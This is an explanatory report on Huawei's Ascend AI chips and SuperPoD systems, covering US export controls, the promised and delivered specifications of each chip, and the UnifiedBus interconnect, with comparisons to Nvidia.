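# Huawei's Ascend AI chip and SuperPoD roadmap, 2025 to 2028

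## What Huawei promised in September 2025 and why

Huawei is a Chinese technology company, based in Shenzhen, that built its business on telecommunications equipment and later moved into phones, cloud computing and chips. Ascend is its line of AI processors, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs). They do the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models, as graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia do elsewhere. The first two, the Ascend 310 and 910, came out in 2018 and 2019.

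On 18 September 2025, Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the company's chip plans at its annual Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave dates up to the end of 2028 for four new chips and for the machines Huawei would build from them, the largest with more than a million NPUs. Xu presented the plan as a way around Huawei's lack of access to the most advanced chip factories, a problem the company could not fix.

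### The export controls

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit onto a disc of silicon and cuts the disc into pieces called dies. A finished chip may hold one die or several. The yield is the share of dies that work, so a lower yield means fewer usable chips from the same silicon. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per operation. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. American export controls limit Huawei's access to chip factories, the tools those factories use, and HBM.

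The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling controlled American goods to the foreign organisations on it. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. That covered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. In a 2026 letter, the chair of the House Select Committee on China wrote that Huawei had still obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, which the letter describes as a front company.

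Huawei's other option is to have its chips made in China, where export controls limit the tools available. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. The United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their rules closer to its own, with incomplete results. In April 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that ASML was still servicing machines already in China and that Japan's Tokyo Electron was still selling key inputs there, and it wanted the United States to consider restricting such sales unilaterally (FDD, 2026).

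In 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), restricting exports to all of China. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world HBM market. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Huawei was buying from them, mostly from Samsung, when the rule came in. The rule also applies to the Korean suppliers, and the stated policy is to presume that licence applications will be denied. Against this background, Huawei promised in the same keynote to supply its own HBM.

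By contrast, the controls on Nvidia keep Huawei's strongest competitor out of the Chinese market. BIS restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, and BIS restricted those too. By August 2025 BIS was willing to allow sales of one of them, the H20, in return for 15% of the proceeds. But the Congressional Research Service reported that Chinese authorities had raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip. So when Xu spoke, both governments had given Chinese buyers reason to doubt their supply of American chips.

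Ascend chips also carried a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could breach US export controls. It believed Huawei had developed the chips in violation of those controls. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the possible penalties include fines, loss of export privileges and imprisonment. These are a serious deterrent to a company with American business, but much less so to a Chinese state telecoms operator.

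Since the keynote, Washington has relaxed the controls on Nvidia's sales in one respect and tightened them in several others. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The US government takes a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At the end of May 2026, the financial news site investingLive (2026) reported that around ten Chinese firms had US clearance to buy the chip, but that Nvidia had shipped none because Chinese regulators had yet to approve the imports.

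The US has tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes guidance of 31 May 2026 under which the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm can no longer avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) presented a rule in force since 19 November 2026 as a way to stop customers from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. The same rule makes it harder for a chip factory to treat an unapproved designer's advanced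 chip as unrestricted, which affects routes like the one through Sophgo.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that several factories and other firms tied to Huawei were not on the Entity List and faced lighter controls than Huawei did. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies and might cover some of these firms, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi Jinping also reached no new agreement on advanced technology when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

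### Xu's argument

Xu had set out the reasoning at Huawei Connect 2024 and repeated it at the start of his 2025 keynote. He said mainland China will lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time", so a reliable supply of computing power must come from the nodes it can use. AI now accounts for most of the demand for computing, and AI work can run across many processors at once. Huawei therefore decided to stop trying to match the best foreign chip one for one and to connect far more chips into a single machine.

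In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that reached a high standard with much less computing than people expected, which suggested that China might not need so much. Xu acknowledged the achievement but argued that artificial general intelligence and AI for robots and other physical systems would still take enormous amounts of computing. Huawei also had a commercial reason to hold this view, since Xu had said in August 2025 that the company would earn its AI money from hardware, and had promised to open up most of its Ascend software by the end of that year. The research firm Forrester took the speech as a statement of independence as much as a product launch. Its *Huawei Connect 2025* summarizes Xu's message as saying that Huawei had to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence.

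Xu's own comparison with Nvidia gives an idea of what the approach costs. Nvidia was planning a system called NVL144 for the second half of 2026. Xu said that Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at about the same time, would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. Divide the first figure by the second and one Nvidia GPU, as Xu counted them, does the work of about eight and a half Ascend chips. (Neither machine existed yet, so this compares one plan with another.)

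The strategy therefore makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Using eight chips in place of one takes more factory capacity, memory and electricity, and export controls restrict the first two. Linking chips lets Huawei use an older manufacturing node, but the company still needs to get a great many good dies out of that node. The links must also be fast, because processors that wait for one another's data add little. Xu acknowledged that existing cables and connections fell well short of what the new machines required, and said that Huawei had closed the gap by drawing on three decades of networking experience.

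### The starting point

Huawei had already launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD in March 2025. It holds up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's best at the time. SuperPoD is Huawei's name for many cabinets of NPUs linked closely enough for engineers to program them as one machine. English-language reports from China often translate the word as "supernode". Huawei Cloud rents out computing on the Atlas 900 A3 under the name CloudMatrix384.

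Its stated computing power is up to 300 PFLOPS. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, an EFLOPS 10^18 and a ZFLOPS 10^21. These figures depend on the number format, because a chip performs more operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8) or 4-bit numbers (FP4) than on 16-bit ones, though with less precision. Xu gave no format for the 300 PFLOPS and listed FP8 among the features that the next generation would add, so the figure can't be compared directly with the FP8 figures for the later machines.

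By September 2025 Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these SuperPoDs for over 20 customers, including internet, telecoms and manufacturing companies. At full size, 300 machines would contain about 115,000 chips. A year later the company put the number of 910C supernodes at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A thousand full-size machines would contain 384,000 chips, fewer than Huawei promised in the keynote for a single installation of the next generation.

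### The dated promises

That installation is a SuperCluster, Huawei's term for many SuperPoDs joined by a network. The table gives each promise as Xu made it in September 2025. Size means FP8 computing power for a chip and the number of chips for a system.

| Product | Promised for | Headline size |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 PFLOPS |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Q4 2026 | up to 8,192 chips |
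| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Q4 2026 | more than 520,000 chips |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Q4 2027 | up to 15,488 chips |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | Q4 2027 | more than 1 million chips |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 PFLOPS |

Huawei plans to release one generation of chips a year, doubling computing power each time. The two 950 chips use the same die with different memory, so they arrive separately. The systems grow faster than the chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD has about 21 times as many chips as the Atlas 900 A3, and 64 of the new SuperPoDs make up the SuperCluster, with a stated 524 EFLOPS in FP8. Xu promised 2 ZFLOPS for the next SuperCluster.

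Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Xu said Huawei was still working out some of the 970's specifications, and he named no system that would use it. In a press release on the day of the speech, Huawei (2025) called the two SuperPoDs the most powerful in the world and expected them to remain so for years, a forecast based on competitors' published plans. The dates have also changed. Huawei now plans to launch its first 960 chip in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

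### What counts as delivery

Xu said that most of the products would be "available" in a given quarter, while the wording for the SuperClusters and the 970 was that they would go on the market or to market. Neither term specifies what has to happen by the date, so the Atlas 950 SuperPoD could be called early, on time or late depending on which event in 2026 is counted. *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026), in the trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that it was due to go on public display for the first time in July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In mid-September Huawei said that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave launch dates for the cloud service based on Ascend 950 clusters of 30 September in China and 30 November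 in the rest of the world.

Five separate tests avoid this:

1. Announced. Huawei has named the product and given a date or a specification. A machine on a conference stand passes this test and no other.
2. On sale. Customers can order the product, or rent time on it.
3. Running at a customer. Someone outside Huawei is using it for their own work. A named customer is better evidence than a statement from Huawei that customers exist.
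4. Meeting the stated specification. The product performs as promised and at the promised size. A customer with a few hundred Ascend 950 chips in one machine does not show that 8,192 of them work together.
5. Shipped in volume. Huawei has delivered enough units for the plan to make a difference to China's supply of computing. For the Atlas 950 SuperCluster the bar is high, since a single one takes more than half a million chips.

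A product does not have to pass them in this order. A chip can ship in large numbers without meeting its specification, and a system can meet its specification at one site but never be installed at a second. If Huawei's own count of machines and customers is accurate, the Atlas 900 A3 had passed the first three by September 2025. Xu also said that those 300 deployments had fully validated the technology that links its chips, though only at a scale of 384 chips per machine.

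## The Ascend 950, 960 and 970 chips and their memory

### One die, two chips

The two Ascend 950 chips share a die but use different memory. Xu assigned the 950PR to prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT to decode and training.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it runs in two stages. Prefill processes the prompt, and decode then produces the answer one token at a time. Both stages use the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The processor has to fetch the weights from the memory beside it before it can calculate with them.

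In prefill, the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of prompt tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Memory bandwidth limits decode, because the chip does little arithmetic for each token relative to the data it reads. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. It also rereads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

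Huawei therefore gave the 950PR a cheap memory, HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT a faster one, HiZQ 2.0. It planned 128 GB with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth for the 950PR, and 144 GB with 4 TB/s for the 950DT.

The 950PR and 950DT were both to do 1 PFLOPS in FP8. At their respective memory speeds, the 950PR can do 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and the 950DT can do 250. Any task with fewer operations per byte leaves some of the processor's capacity unused. In FP8 a weight takes up one byte, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that is writing one answer for one user therefore does two operations per byte, and more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle. To keep the processor busy, the 950PR has to work on about 310 tokens at once and the 950DT on 125. A long prompt easily supplies that many, but in decode the operator has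 to serve many users together to get there.

For a model with 100 GB of weights, the 950PR needs 62.5 milliseconds to read them all once and the 950DT needs 25, so a single user could get at most 16 tokens per second from the 950PR and 40 from the 950DT. Prefill takes 200 billion operations per token for this model, so either chip could process at most 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At these limits, a 5,000-token prompt would take one second on either chip, and a 500-token answer would then take 31 seconds on the 950PR and 12.5 on the 950DT. Real systems fall short of these limits, and many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which cuts the reading time. An operator with both chips can run prefill on the cheaper 950PR and pass the KV cache to the 950DT to generate the answer.

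A shortage of fast memory was probably another reason for Huawei's split. The research group Epoch AI points out that at the start of 2026 China made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips, but plenty of LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. Epoch AI thinks HiBL 1.0, which Huawei calls HBM, is closer to LPDDR. HBM stacks connect to the processor through thousands of very short wires, and the memory modules in a purported photograph of the 950PR sit too far from the processor for that. One unconfirmed photograph is weak evidence, but the memory's speed also supports Epoch AI's view. It is half that of the older 910C, which also had 128 GB and could read it at 3.2 TB/s, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware.

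### Other changes in the 950

Each 950 chip contains two compute dies, as the 910C does, but they are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that each is about 400 mm², compared with about 665 mm² in the 910C. A defect is less likely to fall on a smaller die, so Huawei gets more working dies from the same silicon.

The 950 has less silicon per chip and gets much of its speed from shorter numbers. Huawei added support for 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and the chip's stated speed doubles from 1 PFLOPS in FP8 to 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) cites the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which normally needs 140 GB but fits into 35 GB in FP4. The chip then reads a quarter as much data for each token during decode.

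Using fewer bits reduces precision, since four bits can represent only 16 different values. The MXFP8 and MXFP4 formats, which the 950 supports, reduce this loss by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. Xu said that Huawei's own HiF8 format comes close to the precision of 16-bit numbers while running about as efficiently as FP8, and that its HiF4 format, which arrives with the 960, is more precise than other 4-bit formats on the market.

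Two further changes help the 950 handle irregular data. Xu said the chip would combine two ways of processing data, SIMD and SIMT. SIMD applies one instruction to a whole block of numbers, which works well when the numbers are next to each other in memory. In SIMT, many threads run the same program, but each can fetch its data from a different place. Nvidia's GPUs use SIMT, so programmers used to Nvidia should find the 950 more familiar than earlier Ascend chips. Huawei also reduced the minimum memory fetch from 512 bytes to 128. This helps recommendation systems, which look up many small entries scattered across very large tables. On the older chips, they could fetch four times as much data as they needed.

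The links to other chips were to run at 2 TB/s, about 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's 784 GB/s.

### The 960, the 970 and Nvidia

Xu promised 2 PFLOPS in FP8 for the 960 and 4 PFLOPS for the 970, with twice as much in FP4. Forrester listed 288 GB of memory for both, at 9.6 TB/s on the 960 and 14.4 TB/s on the 970. The 960 would read the 100 GB model in 10.4 milliseconds and the 970 in 6.9.

Better manufacturing will contribute little to this. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same process as the 950, and the 970 to move to one that fits only about 20% more transistors. Huawei therefore has to use larger dies or more dies per package. Larger dies are more likely to have defects, and larger packages are harder to assemble and waste more good silicon when they fail.

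Nvidia is far ahead in arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI, the 950DT does about half as many FP8 operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and has similar memory speed. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 does 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, against the 950DT's 2. But the B300's memory is only twice as fast, at 8 TB/s, so the 950DT is much less far behind in decode than in prefill. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000, half of what it assumed for a B300. At those prices, a buyer gets the same memory speed per dollar from either company, but 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia.

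Nvidia scheduled its next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026, with memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s. Xu's comparison with the NVL144, a Rubin system with 144 GPU dies, implied that each die matches about 8.5 Ascend chips. Each Rubin package holds two dies, so the ratio per packaged chip is about 17, close to the gap of 17.5 that Epoch AI expects in 2027.

These are all peak figures. Epoch AI thinks the gap is wider in practice because Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA and achieves less of the hardware's peak performance. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but went back to Nvidia without completing a training run.

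### Delivery of the 950PR

Huawei met its first-quarter deadline for the first chip. On 20 March 2026 it introduced the 950PR at a partner conference in Shenzhen, along with the Atlas 350, a server accelerator card that was the first product to contain the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) noted that Huawei had given no precise availability date, but considered the deadline met. Epoch AI also puts the start of mass production in that quarter.

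There is less evidence that customers had the chip by the end of March. On 27 March, a week after the launch, RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) cited two insiders who said that customer tests had gone well and that large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, planned to place orders.

The card is also weaker than the chip Xu described. It has 112 GB of memory instead of 128, memory bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s instead of 1.6, and 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4 compute, 22% less than promised. Huawei specifies two versions of the 950PR, and the card uses the smaller one, which has 28 working cores. The larger version has 32 cores and all of the promised memory, but its 0.92 PFLOPS in FP8 is still 8% below the plan. The full die has 36 cores. Huawei may well be switching off faulty cores and selling the rest of the die as a slower product, as chip companies often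 do.

Huawei advertised the card as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 in FP4. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody can verify this, because the H20 does not support FP4 natively. The card uses 600 watts, 200 more than the H20. RTHK reported a price of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan for the chip, while Tom's Hardware repeated a figure of 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) but advised scepticism.

### Delivery of the 950DT

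Xu had promised the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, and Huawei (2026) kept that date in its April slides. The chip began to appear in public well before then. In June, DIGITIMES's *Huawei Cloud targets Agentic AI race with Ascend 950DT* (2026) linked it to the company's cloud business. On 17 July Huawei showed a working machine in Shanghai, 李 (2026) reported in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But on 1 September 中财网's *国产AI芯片加速替代 昇腾950DT量产在即* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, still described mass production as imminent.

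The first dated evidence of use outside Huawei comes from later that month. Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, launched a cluster with room for up to 1,024 of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The Russian site did not say how many were installed. It also reported that a different operator, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, had started running a cluster in the southern port of Shantou in mid-November. ServerNews called Shantou the first 950DT cluster, although it had dated the Shanghai launch to September. Huawei kept its promise on either date, since September is before the promised quarter and November is within it. Huawei also opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers abroad on the planned date, 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud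 brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

Huawei has kept to the memory speed it promised but not the capacity. Its *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* list 96 GB for each of the 64 chips in a cabinet, a third less than the 144 GB Xu announced. The *Atlas 650E Server Specifications*, for an air-cooled machine with eight chips, also list 96 GB per chip. The table compares these products with what Huawei promised, with computing power in PFLOPS per chip.

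| Chip | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, promised | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR in the Atlas 350 card | 0.80 | 1.56 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| 950DT, promised | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 0.92 | 1.78 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 650E server | 0.80 | 1.56 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |

A 96 GB chip could not hold the 100 GB model from the earlier example, so an operator would have to split it across two chips. The links are also slower than promised, at 1.68 TB/s in both machines. Huawei specifies a 950DT with 144 GB, and one with all 36 cores that slightly exceeds 1 PFLOPS in FP8, but neither machine uses either version. The smaller memories let Huawei equip 50% more chips from the same supply of HiZQ.

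All of these speeds are Huawei's own theoretical peaks. No independent benchmark or teardown of the 950DT seems to have been published by early December 2026. Without a teardown, outsiders can't be sure what HiZQ 2.0 is or who made it. A teardown of the 910C revealed dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### The revised dates and specifications

On 17 September 2026 David Wang, by then Huawei's rotating chairman, also split the 960 into two chips. AsiaOne reported that the 960DT would come in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Wang kept the 970 in 2028 and added a 980 for 2029. In early December, Violante (2026) gave the same dates for the 960DT and the 980 in *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, but treated the information as rumour.

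Huawei originally planned a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. There are now two chips, the 960DT, due three quarters earlier than that date, and the 960PR, due one quarter earlier. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reported the same differences from Wang's announcement, and Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, gave a range of three to nine months for the pair. Some headlines said that Huawei's next chip would arrive nine months early, but that applies only to the 960DT, and the complete 960 series is three months ahead.

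Even a nine-month gain may be a slight overstatement. Xu said in 2025 that the 960 would be "available" in the promised quarter, whereas the new dates are for a launch. Huawei launched the Atlas 350 without saying when customers could have the card. If it does the same with the 960DT, customers will get the chip less than nine months ahead of the original schedule.

Huawei also revised some of the specifications. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) lists the new ones, based on a report in The Register. Computing power is again in PFLOPS.

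| Chip | Date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960, 2025 plan | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970, 2025 plan | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 970, revised | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

The 960DT is the original 960 under a new name, and the 960PR is an additional chip with slower memory. The 960PR's design takes the reasoning behind the 950PR further, with 833 FP8 operations for every byte the chip can fetch from memory. Its FP4 throughput is also twice that of the 960DT, although the two match in FP8. If both figures are right, the 960PR and 960DT probably use different dies, unlike the two 950 chips, which might explain why they come out half a year apart.

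Huawei has cut the 970's planned FP8 speed by a tenth, so it would fall just short of double the 960's, although Xu had said each generation would double it. But Huawei has also raised the 970's planned FP4 speed by 75%, to 14 PFLOPS, and its link bandwidth from 4 to 4.4 TB/s. These changes would help models that run in 4-bit formats but slightly slow work that needs 8 bits. In FP4, the 970 would be slightly faster than the B300, which Nvidia already sells.

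Huawei plans for the 980's memory to run at more than two and a half times the speed of the 970's. Its long-term answer to its manufacturing problem is LogicFolding, a way of stacking layers of processor circuits. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip to use LogicFolding before 2030, so the 980 would have to reach its planned figures without it.

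## UnifiedBus and the SuperPoD and SuperCluster systems

### Copper, glass and distance

A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would fill 160 cabinets in a hall of 1,000 square metres. Of these, 128 would hold 64 NPUs each and 32 would hold communications equipment. In his keynote, Xu explained why existing cables could not join so many chips into one machine. Copper cables carry a lot of data but reach only far enough to connect two cabinets. Optical fibre can cross the hall but is less reliable. Existing links between cabinets also carried only about a fifth of the data the design needed, and their delay of about 3 microseconds (µs) was too long.

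*UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025), a set of slides by the chief scientist of Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon, gives a rate of 3.9 brief optical dropouts a day for a machine with 512 processors. At the same rate per chip, a machine with 8,192 processors would have 62 a day, or one every 23 minutes. An ordinary network resends the lost data. In a SuperPoD, however, a processor can read another chip's memory directly, and it waits until the data arrives. According to Liao, a dropout of more than 100 milliseconds can make the chip fail.

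Huawei therefore builds in spare capacity. Each optical module has backup lanes, and a second module can take over if the first fails. The link hardware resends corrupted data itself, and Xu said it detects a fault and switches to another light path in around 100 nanoseconds. Huawei claims that its optical links are 100 times more reliable as a result, which would reduce the 62 dropouts a day to fewer than one. Each cabinet also has a spare 65th NPU.

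Xu also claimed a reach of more than 200 metres and a latency of 2.1 µs, without saying whether the latency was for one direction or a round trip. Light takes about 1 µs to travel through 200 metres of fibre, so a 2.1 µs round trip at full reach would leave almost no time for the switches and chips. Huawei's April 2026 slides, *AI Full Stack Redefined*, give a round-trip latency of 3 µs, down from 7 µs in a conventional cluster. That is better than Xu promised if he meant one direction, but 43% slower if he meant a round trip.

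### How UnifiedBus works

UnifiedBus is a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging data. An ordinary AI system uses several protocols: PCIe between a processor and the cards around it, NVLink between Nvidia's GPUs, and Ethernet or InfiniBand between servers. Converting data between them takes time. Huawei uses UnifiedBus for all of these connections. The protocol links devices as peers, so one NPU can get data from another without going through a central processor.

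Li (2026) explains in *OpenURMA* how this saves time. Suppose a processor needs 64 bytes from another machine's memory. On a conventional network, it writes a request into a queue and alerts the network card. The card fetches the request, sends it, and records that the reply has arrived. The processor then reads that record. Each step crosses the PCIe connection, and the four crossings take about 1.5 µs of the 2 µs total. The data spends only about 0.2 µs on the wire.

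UnifiedBus puts the network controller on the chip, beside the processor cores. All the memory in a SuperPoD shares one set of addresses, so a core can read another chip's memory with an ordinary load instruction. The controller turns the instruction into a packet, and the reply goes straight back to the core. Large transfers still use a queue, because the core would otherwise have to wait for every piece.

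The controller's records must also fit on the chip. A conventional card stores about 512 bytes for each pairing of a local application with a remote one. With 1,024 of each, the records take up 537 MB, far more than the card's memory can hold. UnifiedBus keeps one record for each application and one for each remote machine, so the number of records is the sum of the two counts instead of their product. The total is then about 110 KB.

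Li, of Pine AI, built an open version of the protocol from Huawei's public specification and compared it with the conventional method in simulation. Fetching 64 bytes took about 500 ns with UnifiedBus and 2,186 ns without it. The simulation included only two machines and none of Huawei's hardware, so it is good evidence for the design but does not measure the speed of an Atlas 950. The older 384-chip machine already had shared memory. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how any of its NPUs can read or write the memory of any other.

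Huawei saves money by not giving every pair of chips an equally fast connection. In Liao's design, the 64 NPUs in a cabinet form a mesh of direct links short enough for copper, and a single layer of switches connects the cabinets optically. *UB-Mesh* (2025) explains that the NPUs can also forward traffic for one another and send data by longer routes to use spare links. Liao says such a network costs a fifth as much as a conventional one.

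This works because chips that train a model together exchange most of their data within groups. Liao gives the example of a model with 2 trillion parameters, where engineers divide the work in five ways at once, and two of those ways account for 99% of the traffic. A group that divides the work in both of these ways has 2,048 chips, enough to fill 32 cabinets, which is a reason to build a SuperPoD of thousands of chips and not just a very fast cabinet.

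### From SuperPoD to SuperCluster

Huawei builds a SuperCluster by connecting SuperPoDs through another network with less bandwidth per chip. Customers can choose RoCE, an established way of accessing remote memory over Ethernet, or UBoE, which is UnifiedBus over Ethernet. Xu recommended UBoE because it needs fewer switches and optical modules and has lower latency.

UBoE wraps UnifiedBus data in ordinary internet packets so that a customer's existing Ethernet switches can forward it. *UnifiedBus over Ethernet (UBoE)* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) specifies that UBoE does not support skipping the transport layer, the part of the protocol that manages delivery. Direct memory access inside a SuperPoD relies on skipping that layer, according to Wei's *Debriefing the Open Innovation Platform for UnifiedBus*, a presentation from Huawei's network laboratory. Chips in different SuperPoDs therefore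 probably can't use the fastest kind of memory access when UBoE connects them. Huawei's description of both a SuperPoD and a SuperCluster as one computer fits the SuperPoD much better.

In September 2026 Huawei (2026) named the whole approach the Peerium Computing Architecture and said it could make a million processors work as one. Peerium combines the shared addresses and peer connections of UnifiedBus with a programming model called Nested BSP. BSP stands for bulk synchronous parallel, a scheme that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1990. Each processor works on its own part, exchanges results with the others, and waits until the whole exchange is complete before starting the next step. In the nested version, groups of processors can do this within larger groups, which suits a machine with faster links inside a cabinet than between buildings.

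Huawei's claim that Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm" is marketing. The first products to use the architecture are the Atlas 950 systems Xu had announced a year earlier. According to Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work*, Huawei says such computers could train models with up to 40 trillion parameters. Huawei has not yet demonstrated this.

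### The open specification

Xu released the technical specification for UnifiedBus 2.0 during the keynote and invited other companies to build products with it. The specification covers layers from the physical signals up to the commands that software uses. Companion documents cover the firmware, the operating system and the software that pools memory across machines. But Wei lists several things the specification does not define, including how switches buffer data and mark congestion. A company making its own UnifiedBus switch would have to work these out itself.

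Liao had promised in August 2025 to publish the protocol for anybody "like a free license", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei to open source its UB-Mesh data center-scale interconnect soon* (2025). One of the companion documents, Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025), carries the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit Huawei. The licence does not cover patents, so it would not by itself protect a company that sold UnifiedBus chips from patent claims. Huawei has also opened the source code of the software that the document describes, and Li notes that the kernel driver and user library are open too. The Ascend 950's implementation of the protocol remains closed.

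Huawei updated the specification to version 2.0.1 on 30 May 2026. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)* describes clearer rules for mapping memory addresses and explicit support for the main processor families, including x86 and ARM. It also reports that more than 30,000 business users in 26 countries have downloaded the specification.

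No outside company appears to have announced a processor or switch that uses UnifiedBus, though. Li's open version runs in simulators and on reprogrammable chips, and Wei describes test platforms for universities. The UBoE document is a draft by three Huawei engineers, not an internet standard. Architects' Tech Alliance suggests that the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Biren could adopt the protocol, but both would then depend on technology from Huawei, a competitor.

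### Checking the targets

Huawei's headline figures are mostly simple multiplication, and they are consistent with the chips it planned in 2025.

| Target | Calculation | Result | Huawei's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, FP8 | 8,192 × 1 PFLOPS | 8.2 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS |
| Its memory | 8,192 × 144 GB | 1,180 TB | 1,152 TB |
| Its link bandwidth | 8,192 × 2 TB/s | 16.4 PB/s | 16.3 PB/s |
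| Atlas 950 SuperCluster, chips | 64 × 8,192 | 524,288 | more than 520,000 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster, FP8 | 524,288 × 1 PFLOPS | 524 EFLOPS | 524 EFLOPS |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD, FP8 | 15,488 × 2 PFLOPS | 31 EFLOPS | 30 EFLOPS |

(The memory figures differ because Huawei counted 1,024 GB to the terabyte.)

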